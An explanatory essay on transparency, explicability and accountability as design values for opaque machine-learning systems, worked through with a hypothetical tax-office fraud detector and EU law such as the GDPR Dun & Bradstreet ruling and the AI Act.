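# Transparency, explicability and accountability as design values for machine-learning systems whose learning humans cannot follow

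## How trained systems come to behave in ways nobody wrote

Machine learning is a way of making software in which people supply examples and a learning procedure, and the computer works out the rule that connects inputs to outputs. Banks use it to score loan applicants, hospitals to read scans, and translation services to translate text. The people who build such a system often cannot tell how it reaches its outputs or how it came to behave as it does. This is called opacity. Umbrello and van de Poel (2021) argued in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles* that opacity requires designers to attend to transparency, explicability and accountability. Roughly, this means that people should be able to find out about the system, understand it, and hold someone responsible for it.

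### What training does

In older software, a programmer writes the rule and the computer applies it to data. The philosopher Walmsley (2020) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency* that machine learning reverses this, with humans providing the data and the computer coming up with the rules.

A neural network, the kind of model behind most recent AI, takes in numbers (the pixels of a scan, the fields of a form), multiplies them by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple function to each sum. It repeats this layer by layer until it produces an output. Training usually starts from random weights. The computer runs an example through the network and measures how far the output is from the right answer. It then works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error, and adjusts the weight slightly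 in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this process, often millions of times.

A model with a single weight can illustrate the whole training procedure. Suppose it predicts y by multiplying x by a weight w, and the one training example pairs x = 2 with y = 6. If w starts at 1, the prediction is 2 and the squared error is (2 − 6)² = 16. The slope of that error with respect to w is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so raising w slightly will lower the error. With a step size of 0.05, w rises by 0.8 to 1.8, the prediction rises to 3.6 and the squared error drops to 5.76. Another step takes w to 2.28 and the squared error to about 2.07. With more steps, w settles at 3, a value that the programmer's procedure for adjusting w derived from the example.

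Anyone can see that this model triples its input. But a large language model has billions of weights, which training adjusts all together, and a single weight rarely corresponds to anything people have a word for.

People may fail to follow how the finished model turns an input into an output, or how training produced a model that does so, and they can understand one without the other. In the toy model the computation is easy to follow, but nobody can tell from the number 3 whether it came from one example or a thousand, or whether the examples were any good. The reverse also happens. In 2018 news broke that a recruiting tool Amazon had developed was marking down CVs that contained words relating to women. Amazon had trained it on years of CVs from earlier applicants and employees, most of them men. Walmsley counts this case as not particularly opaque, because people can see what went wrong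 by looking at the training data. They could explain roughly how the behaviour arose without reading any weights, but only in hindsight, and they could not have said which CVs produced which penalty.

Umbrello and van de Poel do not distinguish between understanding how a system learned and understanding how the finished network computes. They begin with the worry that humans may not understand how a system learned something, but their definition of "opaque" is about inspecting the finished network. The distinction matters to designers because the two problems have different remedies. A simpler model makes the computation easier to read, and good records of data and training help someone reconstruct the learning, but neither remedy helps much with the other problem.

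### Where opacity comes from

In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity, and Hayes, van de Poel and Steen adopt her distinction in *Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools* (2022).

One source of opacity is secrecy. Owners withhold information to protect intellectual property or to stop people from gaming the system. The standard example is COMPAS, a tool that courts in several US states have used to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Walmsley notes that its owner treats the calculations as trade secrets and does not release them for public audit. Hayes and colleagues add the case where people do not know that an automated system is making decisions about them.

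Another is lack of technical skill. Most people cannot read code or a statistical model, however freely the owner hands it over.

The remaining source is a mismatch between how these models compute and how people reason. A trained network combines a great many quantities at once, in mathematical terms that need not correspond to any human concept. Both experts and laypeople run into this mismatch.

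Disclosure fully solves only the problem of secrecy, and it also lets people who learn which inputs lead to which outputs adjust their inputs to get the result they want. It can help people who lack the skill to read the material if a journalist, regulator or expert witness reads it for them. It does very little about the mismatch between how the network computes and how people reason. The company that owns the network already has every weight and can print out every multiplication, yet it still cannot follow how the network works. Publishing the weights is useful because more people can test the model, but they start with no better understanding of it than the owner has.

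This is also roughly how trained systems differ from older software. Walmsley cites the philosopher Scott Robbins for the view that automation built from hand-written rules is opaque only when an institution wants to hide how it decides. That seems a little too strong, since a program of several million lines can be too long for any one person to follow. Still, each line had an author who presumably had a reason for it, whereas the weights in a trained system have no such author to ask.

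Whether the mismatch is permanent depends partly on what "opaque" means. Hayes and colleagues compare two definitions from the philosophy of science. Paul Humphreys calls a process opaque to someone who does not know all its relevant elements, and *essentially* opaque if that person, given their nature, could never know them all. By the first standard, nearly every large model is opaque to everybody. Claus Beisbart defines opacity as how hard it is to come to know and understand why an outcome arose, and says that what counts as relevant depends on the aim of the inquiry. Hayes and colleagues mostly side with Beisbart. His definition is more useful for design because difficulty comes in degrees, and a better tool or a simpler model can reduce it.

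### Why leaving out a forbidden input is not enough

Umbrello and van de Poel build their argument around the value of freedom from bias, using an imaginary fraud detection system at a tax office as their example. Bias here means that a computer system systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. Designers traditionally turn freedom from bias into a restriction on inputs, such as forbidding the system to use ethnicity. This fails when a permitted input, such as a postal code, is a proxy for ethnicity, meaning that it carries much of the same information.

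The arithmetic is worth doing once, with invented numbers. Suppose past loan officers refused 30% of applicants from group B and 10% from group A, wherever they lived. Two districts have equally many applicants. Group B makes up 80% of them in Northside and 20% in Southside. A developer deletes the group variable and trains a model to predict refusal from the district alone. The prediction that minimises squared error is each district's average refusal rate:

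- Northside: 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10% = 26%
- Southside: 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 10% = 14%

Within each group, the district made no difference to the old decisions, but living in Northside now nearly doubles an applicant's score. Members of group B receive an average score of 23.6%, and members of group A receive 16.4%. Deleting the group variable cut the gap from 20 points to about 7. If the developer adds more inputs that correlate with group membership, such as first names or schools, the gap widens again towards 20.

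A careful designer can also remove known proxies, correct a skewed training set, and avoid training on prejudiced human decisions. Umbrello and van de Poel acknowledge these measures but say they don't guarantee an unbiased system. A trained network can behave as if it followed a rule that nobody encoded and that nobody can easily derive from the network's units. If that rule is biased, they call the bias *emergent*, an unintended and unforeseen consequence of how the system learned. They call it *opaque* if a person who inspects the network may not be able to detect it. The bias in Amazon's recruiting tool was emergent but not very opaque.

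"Emergent bias" also has an older meaning. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum used the phrase in 1996 for bias that arises in use, typically some time after the design is complete, because social values have changed or because the actual users differ from the ones the designers expected (Simon, Wong and Rieder, 2020, *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach*). Umbrello and van de Poel mean bias that comes from learning, which may already be present at release.

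The argument rests on a hypothetical case, and its crucial step is only that a network "might conceivably" end up following a biased rule. Real cases do support the claim that bias can emerge without anyone programming it. Amazon's tool penalised women's CVs without anyone needing to ask it to. In another of Walmsley's examples, Google Translate used to turn a Turkish sentence with a genderless pronoun into "he is a doctor" and a parallel one into "she is a nurse", having picked up the pattern from millions of texts on the web. But the skew was visible in the data in both cases, so they are weaker evidence that bias survives a thorough clean-up. Testing that requires experiments in which researchers control the training data.

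Umbrello and van de Poel suggest that developers can train the system to be fair as well as effective, by making an unbiased selection of cases part of what the training rewards. This should help with any bias that somebody has thought to measure, but it will not help much with the unanticipated biases that the word "emergent" was meant to describe.

Umbrello and van de Poel therefore conclude that machine learning needs norms that traditional technologies did not. A designer can check a payroll program's code against the requirement before anyone uses it, but the same check on a trained model is incomplete, so other precautions have to make up for it. Some of the new norms are technical requirements. Others apply after release, such as continued monitoring, because a system that keeps learning may lose, or "disembody", a value its designers had built in. Still others concern which learning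 techniques to use, and sometimes rule one out.

### Value sensitive design

Umbrello and van de Poel present these norms as an extension of value sensitive design, a method for building ethical values into a technology. Friedman and colleagues at the University of Washington began developing it in the mid-1990s. The method combines three kinds of investigation, which designers can carry out in any order and usually repeat.

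Conceptual investigations identify which values are at stake, what each one means, and whom the technology affects, including people who will never use it. Bank staff use a loan-scoring model, for example, but the applicants have more to lose. Empirical investigations use surveys, interviews, observation or experiments to find out how the people affected understand the values and which they put first. Simon and colleagues mention that this work can also reveal differences between what people say and what they do. Technical investigations examine how the properties of an existing technology help or hinder a value, or try to design a new technology that supports it.

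Friedman and colleagues listed thirteen values that matter for information systems. The list includes accountability, privacy, trust, courtesy and calmness, but not transparency or explicability. Some critics dislike set lists and would rather draw the values from the people affected. Umbrello and van de Poel see merit in this but still want a list for AI, to guard against overlooking the typical problems. Opacity makes their case stronger than they say, because someone who doesn't know that a model scored them is unlikely to bring it up in an interview.

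This version of the method uses seven published principles for socially beneficial AI as its norms. One of them is to fit explanations to the person receiving them and to be open about what the system is for. Designers then use a diagram called a value hierarchy to move from values to norms to checkable requirements.

### The three values

Transparency is openness about a system's purpose, data, workings and use to those with reason to know. Hayes and colleagues give a stricter definition, in which something (X) is transparent when relevant and understandable information about it is available and accessible to some audience (A) and sufficient for that audience's purpose (P). For example, a civil-liberties group might want to check whether a score predicting reoffending is fair. If the score's owner has the information but refuses to share it, the information is available but not accessible.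 It is hardly more accessible if the owner buries it in a footnote that no search turns up. If the owner sends a file of raw weights, the group has access to something it cannot understand.

For this reason Hayes and colleagues resist equating transparency with a willingness to disclose. An organisation can publish everything in a form nobody can understand, and a leak can make an organisation somewhat transparent against its will. It also follows that nobody can say whether a system is transparent without specifying the audience and the purpose. Walmsley also distinguishes "outward" transparency, which concerns the relations between a system, its developers, its users and the media, from "functional" transparency, which concerns the system's inner workings. Outward transparency may be straightforward to achieve, but functional transparency is often much harder, for the reasons Burrell gave.

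Explicability is the principle that people should be able to understand how a system works and that someone should be responsible for the way it works. Floridi and Cowls (2019), in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, compared six prominent sets of AI principles, containing 47 principles, from bodies that included a House of Lords committee and the industry-backed Partnership on AI. Much of the material fitted the four principles of bioethics: do good, do no harm, respect autonomy, and be just. All six documents also included, under varying names, a demand to understand how AI systems make decisions and to hold those decisions to account, which the four principles did not cover. Floridi and Cowls made this demand a fifth principle, explicability, under which explanations of how a system works should suit laypeople, such as patients, as well as engineers.

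Luciano Floridi and a larger group had already proposed the same framework in 2018 through AI4People, a European forum that Floridi chaired. In April 2019 the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which list explicability as one of four principles, along with respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm and fairness. Floridi and Cowls report that the guidelines largely adopted their framework and influenced an AI recommendation that reached 42 countries through the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. They also disclose that Floridi was a member of the expert group. The repeated appearance of explicability in official documents therefore reflects the spread of one proposal more than independent agreement. According to the European Commission, the expert group presented a self-assessment checklist for developers and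 deployers, based on its guidelines, in July 2020.

*Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2023), which supports the principle's use in medicine, acknowledges that the word works as an "umbrella term" and cites other researchers who divide it into four parts rather than two: disclosure, intelligibility, interpretability and explainability. Umbrello and van de Poel use the term loosely. The list of values in their abstract includes "explicability", but the matching list in their conclusion has "explainability", which usually doesn't cover who is accountable.

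Accountability is a relation between people or organisations. An actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a regulator or a parliament, which can question the actor, pass judgment and impose consequences. A bank that understands its scoring model perfectly is still not accountable if it answers to nobody. A bank can also be accountable for a model it does not understand, because it can hear an appeal and reverse a refusal without knowing how the model arrived at it. Walmsley suggests that where functional transparency is out of reach, people should at least be able to contest an output.

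The definitions differ on whether there can be accountability without understanding. Umbrello and van de Poel describe the accountable agent as one who understands how the system works "and is thus responsible" for what it does. Taken literally, the "thus" makes responsibility depend on understanding, so nobody is responsible for a system that nobody understands. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Floridi and Cowls take a similar view when they say that knowing whom to hold accountable requires an adequate understanding of why a bad outcome arose. The definition in terms of a forum requires less, because a company that deploys a model it cannot follow has still made a decision, and a regulator can ask it to justify that decision.

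## Deciding what must be explained, to whom, and how it will be tested

An opaque system does not automatically need an explanation, because a bank, for example, can take responsibility for a model it does not understand. Explanations cost money to build and may make the system less accurate, and a misleading explanation can be worse than none. Before choosing a technique, a designer has to decide which of the system's decisions need explaining, who will use the explanations, and what would count as failing to provide them.

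Umbrello and van de Poel imagine a tax office that uses a neural network to flag tax declarations that a civil servant should look at more closely. The network's inputs include the amount owed, the exemptions claimed and any earlier suspicion of fraud. The office could train the network to imitate its experienced staff, or give it feedback on which inspected declarations turned out to be fraudulent.

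### When somebody owes an explanation

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, attaches the duty to explain to particular decisions, whereas most statements of AI principles attach it to AI systems as such. Robbins's daughter owes an explanation when she hits her brother, but not when she bursts into dance and can't say why. Similarly, a refused loan needs a justification whether a clerk or a computer refused it, but a move in a game of Go does not. On this view, the same list of decisions that need reasons applies to people and AI.

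Some useful systems are then exempt from the duty to explain. A bank's fraud model may block a card until the customer confirms the payment, so the customer makes the final decision. Another program checks emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. Robbins reports that it is 93% accurate, compared with 73% for human operators, and detects an arrest about 30 seconds sooner. Requiring explanations from every system would keep this program out of use.

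These examples are riskier than they look. Robbins says the emergency-call program cannot cause harm, because any cardiac arrest it misses would have gone unnoticed without it, but concedes in a footnote that operators may stop listening for themselves. Robbins also exempts a program that classifies moles from the duty to explain, since a positive result leads only to a biopsy. But a patient who gets a false negative goes home with a melanoma. Basing the duty of explanation on the decision seems right, as long as the designer also counts decisions to do nothing.

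For decisions that do need reasons, Robbins argues that a person can check an explanation only if they already know which considerations are acceptable, and that anyone who knows this could write those considerations into an ordinary program and do without machine learning. That conclusion does not always follow. A loan officer may know that income, debts and savings are all fair to consider without knowing how much each should count, which training works out. People can also recognise a bad reason that they would never have thought to forbid. The objection holds where nobody can tell good reasons from bad ones, as with a program that explains each brushstroke of a modern painting.

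Medicine offers a different reason to do without explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, argues that where doctors lack causal knowledge, ranking explainability above accuracy harms patients, who go undiagnosed or undergo needless tests. He considers proven accuracy enough. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma largely agree but require more than a good test score. Their standard would exclude a program that predicted criminality from photographs of faces, however well it scored, because experts do not regard faces as reliable evidence of criminality.

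*Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) describes both positions and gives the main reply. Even if only outcomes matter, the model's accuracy is the wrong measure, because a doctor or official usually decides what to do with the output, and may ignore a good system or follow a bad one. In one hiring experiment, recruiters with an 85% accurate assistant did worse than recruiters with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they put in less effort. So the tax office needs to measure how well its inspectors and the detector do together. Buijsman admits that most current explanation methods have done little to improve such results, and that if an opaque system still produces better outcomes in practice, the outcome-based objection to it fails.

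Interpretability may also affect whether people use a system. Clinicians may prefer a system they can understand to a more accurate one they cannot, and Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard argue in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (2022) that this preference alone gives designers a reason to build interpretable systems.

Human decision-makers are opaque too. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistic standard because they overestimate how transparent humans are. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, rejects the argument after reducing it to two premises: opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and if so, it is a mistake to be concerned that AI should be more transparent.

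The premise about humans has decent support. Peters (2024) points out in *Living with Uncertainty* that scientists who classify data themselves cannot rule out that irrelevant features unconsciously influenced them, yet their colleagues can still have good grounds to trust the result. According to Young (2022), Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues suspect that people are more lenient with judges and doctors because they wrongly believe they understand how humans decide.

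But the conclusion does not follow, because if inspectors and detectors are both opaque, the tax office could reasonably ask more of both. Scale also matters. Two hundred inspectors have different prejudices that partly cancel out, while one detector repeats the same mistake on every declaration in the country. Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) note in *The Case Against Explainability* that having to justify decisions makes officials decide more slowly and carefully, but has no such effect on an algorithm. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, likewise defend a double standard for certain kinds of situation.

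All of this treats explanation mainly as a way to improve decisions. Kate Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation* (2022), starts from the person affected by a decision, who needs explanations for what she calls informed self-advocacy. In Buijsman's summary, people need to navigate systems of rules to reach their goals, and afterwards to be able to have mistakes and unfairness corrected. A taxpayer who knows that missing receipts draw scrutiny can keep them, and one who learns that last year's inspection began with a wrong address can correct it. Such explanations matter even if the tax office would have made the same decisions without them.

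Wasserman Rozen and colleagues doubt that machine-made explanations can serve such a right. They identify four functions of giving reasons in law: improving the decision, helping people challenge it, respecting them as agents, and strengthening the decision-maker's authority. They think automatic explanations do badly at all but the last, which is worrying because people may then accept decisions they ought to challenge. They cite research in which people complied more readily with a computer's request when it came with an empty justification. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* also describes the explanations people want as difficult or impossible to extract from automated systems, and recommends judging those systems by their outcomes instead.

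These objections are strongest where no human decides anything, and weaker in a tax office where an inspector must sign the letter. A taxpayer who has the rules, the data the office holds and the main reason for its interest can also do a good deal to advocate for themselves without a full account of the network.

Where people cannot understand a system at all, Walmsley tentatively proposes contestability instead. A human could review challenges, developers could ask users about accuracy and fairness before release, and engineers could treat successful challenges as errors when they retrain the model. Walmsley acknowledges difficulties with these approaches. Review takes time, and reviewers have their own biases. Learning from complaints works for music recommendations because the listener and the service want much the same thing, but a defendant and the state do not. Retraining on challenges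 would also teach the model most about people who have the time and confidence to complain.

Contestability works best against factual mistakes. Buijsman sees no good alternative to knowing the reasoning behind a decision when the taxpayer accepts every fact but disputes the conclusion. Discrimination is also hard for one person to contest. Walmsley notes that statistics can reveal a general bias against a group, but an institution can usually find a plausible excuse in a single case.

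Buijsman proposes keeping the opaque model away from decisions that need reasons. One health insurer's program automatically pays claims that it scores highly enough. The rest go to employees who assess them without AI help, so a person can explain every rejection. A program for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, suggests which tests to run and leaves the diagnosis to clinicians, who can justify it from the test results. The separation is not perfect, because the insurer's employees know that the program did not approve the claims they assess.

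The tax office can do something similar. The detector selects declarations, and an inspector examines each one and writes the reasons for any penalty without referring to the network. The selection itself remains unexplained. An inspection takes up an honest taxpayer's time and causes worry, so the office still owes some explanation for it, though less than for a penalty.

### What each receiver must be able to do

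Since transparency depends on the audience and its purpose, as Hayes and colleagues argue, a designer can start by writing down what each receiver must be able to do with the explanation. For the tax office, that might look like this:

| Receiver | Must be able to | Needs |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Find out why the detector makes a type of error, and fix it | The model, its training data and its past errors |
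| Operator (the inspector) | Accept, disregard, challenge or overrule a flag | The considerations behind that flag, in the terms of tax practice |
| Affected person (the taxpayer) | Correct wrong data, dispute the reasoning, act differently next year | The reasons and data in their own case, and someone to write to |
| Auditor | Judge whether the whole system is fair and does what the office claims | The goals, results by group, and permission to run tests |
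| Investigator | Reconstruct one case after something has gone wrong | Dated logs, the exact model version, and a record of what the inspector saw |

The same explanation rarely serves two audiences. DeepMind's published account of AlphaGo describes in general terms how the program searches through possible continuations to select a move. That helps an engineer, but as Robbins observes, it doesn't identify the features of a particular move that counted in its favour. Walmsley distinguishes explaining a system in general from explaining one output. A prisoner whom COMPAS has scored at 80% may want to know how his answers to its 137 questions produced that number, while an auditor would rather know how much the tool weighs housing against education across everyone it scores.

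Robbins thinks the explanation should go to the operator, because only someone with expertise can evaluate it. A patient can do nothing with a heat map of a brain scan, and a loan applicant may not know whether a given ratio of debt to income justifies a refusal. Robbins is right if the purpose of the explanation is to control the system. But the applicant may know that the bank has the wrong figure for the debt when the loan officer does not. Robbins also accepts that patients and applicants should sometimes get an explanation for other ethical reasons.

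General information about the system has a similar limit. Hayes and colleagues borrow a scheme from Michele Loi and colleagues in which an organisation publishes an algorithm's goal, how developers turned that goal into something a machine can compute, how well the algorithm performs, and proof that it applies the same rules to everyone. An auditor could do a lot with this information. Buijsman points out that it also lets citizens protest against the whole system, but gives them little help with a single decision.

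### From a value to a pass mark

Designers can read a value hierarchy from the top down to work out what a value requires, or from the bottom up to see what a requirement is for. Umbrello and van de Poel's worked example is about preventing harm in a German COVID-19 data app. For opacity, they point to the norms of fitting explanations to the receiver and presenting information in ways that make sense to people. Another of their norms is falsifiability, which means specifying a requirement so that a test could show the system fails it.

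Applied to explicability in the tax office, the method might produce the following. All the numbers are invented.

| Norm | Design requirement | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors can spot a flag with a bad reason behind it | Each flag lists its main considerations in the terms of tax practice | Of 200 test flags, 40 secretly depend on postal district. Inspectors reject at least 32 of these and at most 16 of the other 160 |
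| The stated reason matches what the model computed | The software derives the reason from the model's own calculation | Replacing the named entry with a typical value removes at least 95% of flags |
| Taxpayers can act on the letter | The letter names the entry that drew attention and how to correct it | 85 of 100 volunteers find the entry and the right remedy |
| Somebody answers for every flag | A named official can withdraw it | Officials rule on 95% of objections within 20 working days |
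| Auditors can check past decisions | The office stores every input and model version | Auditors reproduce 1,000 out of 1,000 randomly chosen outputs |

The test in the top row covers the software and the inspectors together. Testers alter a copy of the detector so that 40 flags depend on postal district. Inspectors then see the explanations and decide which flags to reject. If the explanations hide the district, or if inspectors don't read them, the design fails. The limit on rejecting sound flags stops inspectors from passing by rejecting everything.

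Forty altered flags is a rather small sample. If inspectors would catch only 70% of such flags in the long run, and each flag is an independent trial, they still have about an 11% chance of catching 32 or more and passing. With 200 altered flags and a pass mark of 160, that chance drops to roughly one in a thousand.

Some networks may be unable to pass the test of whether the stated reason matches the computation. If two entries are each enough to trigger a flag, changing only one leaves the flag in place. The office would then have to list both, choose a simpler model, or stop promising a main reason.

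Umbrello and van de Poel also distinguish values that a design must respect from values that it promotes. Respected values, which include explicability, usually become constraints that any acceptable design must meet, while promoted values usually become criteria that the design should satisfy as far as possible. In the tax office, the promoted value might be well-funded public services, and the criterion might be the number of frauds found per 100 inspections.

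The distinction can change which design wins. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the office has three candidates:

| Design | Frauds found per 100 inspections | Altered flags caught, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 25 |
| B | 12 | 34 |
| C | 9 | 38 |

With a constraint of 32 altered flags, A fails, and B beats C because it finds more fraud. If the office instead gave one point per fraud found and one point per ten altered flags caught, A would win with 16.5 points against 15.4 for B and 12.8 for C. A constraint prevents good performance from making up for poor explanations, but choosing B over A means finding 200 fewer frauds in every 10,000 inspections. The choice of pass mark also matters a great deal, so the office has to give a substantive reason for setting it at 32 rather than 30 or 35. If no design passes, the office should give the detector a smaller role or drop it.

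Designers can start from IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard on the transparency of autonomous systems from the engineering association IEEE. It has separate scales for different groups, including users, the wider public, safety certifiers and accident investigators. Each scale runs from 0 (no transparency) to 5. For users, level 1 calls for documentation with example scenarios and general principles of operation, and level 2 for interactive training. At level 3 the user can ask why the system just did what it did, and at level 4 what it would do in a given situation. At level 5 the system continuously explains its behavior and adapts the explanations to the user's needs. A designer can set a target for each group in advance, and an assessor can grade the finished system on the same scales.

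The scales make a single claim of transparency harder to defend, because a system might reach level 4 for investigators and only level 1 for users. But they mostly record whether a feature exists. A button that produces a brief explanation may satisfy level 3 even if the explanation helps no one, so the tax office would still need to set its own pass marks.

The office would also need to keep testing after the first success. Because people's behaviour is hard to predict from a prototype, Umbrello and van de Poel recommend moving from the laboratory to real use in small steps, much as researchers do with new drugs. The office might first test the detector on old declarations, then run it alongside ordinary selection without acting on its results, and then try it in one region.

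### How much to disclose

One risk of disclosing how a system works is that people can game it. Walmsley mentions a trick for automated CV screening in which applicants add the words "Oxford" or "Cambridge" in invisible white text, which does not change their abilities. Umbrello and van de Poel connect such gaming to overreliance on non-causal indicators, which are inputs that correlate with the outcome without producing it.

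If the tax office published its rule for choosing whom to inspect, a larger share of its inspections would fall on honest people. Suppose that 2,000 of 100,000 declarations are fraudulent, and that 60% of the fraudulent ones and 10% of the honest ones claim expenses in round numbers. If the office flags round numbers, it inspects 1,200 fraudulent and 9,800 honest declarations, and about 11% of its inspections find fraud. Once it publishes the rule, three quarters of the fraudsters it would have caught start writing €1,013 instead of €1,000, while honest taxpayers carry on as before. The office still inspects 9,800 honest declarations but only 300 fraudulent ones, so about 3% of its inspections find fraud.

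Disclosure does much less damage when the input is more closely connected to the fraud. If the office announces that it compares declared interest with the figures banks report, the easiest way to avoid a flag is to declare the interest. Some people will move their money to a bank that does not report, but many will declare the interest, as the office wants. A designer can therefore ask what a person would have to do to change each input. Inputs that people can change without changing their conduct are poor candidates for publication, and arguably for the model too.

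Gaming is one objection to full disclosure. *Algorithmic decision-making based on machine learning from big data* also examines the loss of privacy when datasets become public, the damage to companies' competitive position, and how little the public gains from disclosure if the algorithm is too opaque to follow. In *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems*, Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues (2022) arrange values in a circle and place privacy opposite explainability to show that the two can conflict. Trade secrets also raise legal questions.

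Since the receivers need different things, the office can disclose different amounts to each. It can tell the public the detector's purpose, the kinds of data it uses and its error rates for different groups. Once an inspection has started and it is too late to alter the declaration, the office can tell the taxpayer the reason for the flag. It can show auditors everything, under a duty of confidentiality. Taxpayers or their accountants can still work out part of the rule by pooling their letters. The office can partly protect itself by also inspecting a small random sample, which nobody can avoid by adjusting a declaration. The sample also lets the office estimate how much fraud the detector misses.

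The office also has a motive to say too little. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues call the relationship between the person and the institution adversarial, because the person usually wants the explanation to change the result. They point to techniques for manipulating explanations. An institution with something to hide can use the excuse that people might game the system, so an auditor should check whether each withheld item would really help someone cheat.

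### How requirements fail

Vague wording is common. The European Commission's expert group wanted developers to document data and algorithms "to the best possible standard", as Walmsley quotes it. Google promised "relevant explanations", according to Robbins. These phrases may be reasonable statements of principle, but they are useless as design requirements because no test could show that a developer had fallen short.

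Other requirements sound specific but can be met by explanations that cannot be wrong. Suppose the tax office must give a reason for every flag, and tells each flagged taxpayer that their declaration resembled past ones that staff had marked as high risk. This explanation is true of every flag, including those that depend on postal district, and it gives nobody anything to check. Robbins uses a similar sentence about criminals as an example of an inadequate explanation.

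Measuring satisfaction is not much better. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues report that researchers mostly evaluate transparency by how transparent a system seems to its users. They also cite a survey of several hundred papers that found that work on increasing trust and persuasiveness had grown sharply, while work on showing how systems operate had levelled off or declined. If the tax office aimed for an average rating of four out of five for its letters, the staff could reach it by writing friendlier letters.

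Another problem is documents that nobody uses. Yurrita and colleagues break each value down into questions, and then into observable signs that a developer has dealt with them. For performance, the signs include error rates and energy use. For transparency, they are descriptions of the data, disclosure of where models come from, open access, notices to users and regular reports. A tax office could produce everything on that list without helping any taxpayer or inspector understand the detector better.

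A document, like an explanation, needs a reader and a task. The office could test its documents by planting a known fault in a copy of the detector, giving an outside auditor the complete file, and seeing whether the auditor finds the fault within a week. If the auditor finds it without opening half the documents, the office can probably stop writing the unopened ones.

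## What the law requires to be explained and proved

Designers can choose the standard an explanation must meet, but the law imposes some duties to explain. In the European Union, people can demand an explanation of an automated decision about them, regulators can demand records, and people injured by a product can demand evidence in court. Lenders in the United States and Canada work under different rules.

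### What the affected person can demand

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a decision about them solely by automated means and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. Lawyers long disagreed about whether this meant an explanation of the person's own case. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, ruled that it does.

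An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, identified in the judgment as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and had sent her a score that showed very good credit. An Austrian court found in 2019 that this was not enough, but Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had already met its duty. CK sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court asked the CJEU what the company had to disclose.

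An expert appointed by the Vienna court had proposed that the company disclose, among other things, the data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of the scores the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the explanation.

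The CJEU put more weight on whether CK could understand the answer. A company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied", concisely and in plain language, so that the person can see which of their data it used and can contest the decision. Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement, and a company cannot refuse to explain because the calculation is complex. The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

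That leaves the company some choice about what to reveal. Suppose an applicant scores 48 and needs 50. Another €150 of monthly income would add 2 points, and living in a different postal district would add 6. The company tells the applicant that the extra income would have been enough. This is true, and anyone with access to the model can confirm it by rerunning the model with the higher income. The company must also disclose that it used the address, but it is unclear from the judgment whether it must add that the address mattered more.

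The good score Dun & Bradstreet reported to CK did not match the refusal. The CJEU held that if the company's real assessment differed from the reported one, it must explain the difference and how it reached the real result. The Vienna court had also asked whether CK must receive enough information to check that the explanation was true. The CJEU did not grant her that, and pointed only to her separate right to check that her personal data were correct. The case then went back to the Vienna court, because the CJEU interprets EU law and leaves the national court to decide the dispute (CJEU press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025).

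Dun & Bradstreet had also claimed that its method was a trade secret. Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would reveal a trade secret, but the CJEU ruled that the GDPR does not allow this blanket exclusion. A company that claims a secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The same applies if an explanation would reveal other people's data, as the expert's list of scores might have done.

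The legal commentary *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that consumers still have no direct right to the weightings. The CJEU also gave authorities little guidance on how to balance the competing interests, beyond proportionality and the rule that the person must receive some information. Like the tax office, a lender should therefore prepare a short explanation for the applicant and a complete one for the authority, which can compare the two.

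A company cannot avoid these duties just by having an employee sign off each score. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If a loan officer really weighs the score against other evidence, the GDPR right may not apply.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers some of those mixed decisions. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives opacity as a reason for the law, because it can make unfair treatment hard to detect. The Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and sorting job applications, and AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. The Act calls the company that develops a system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer.

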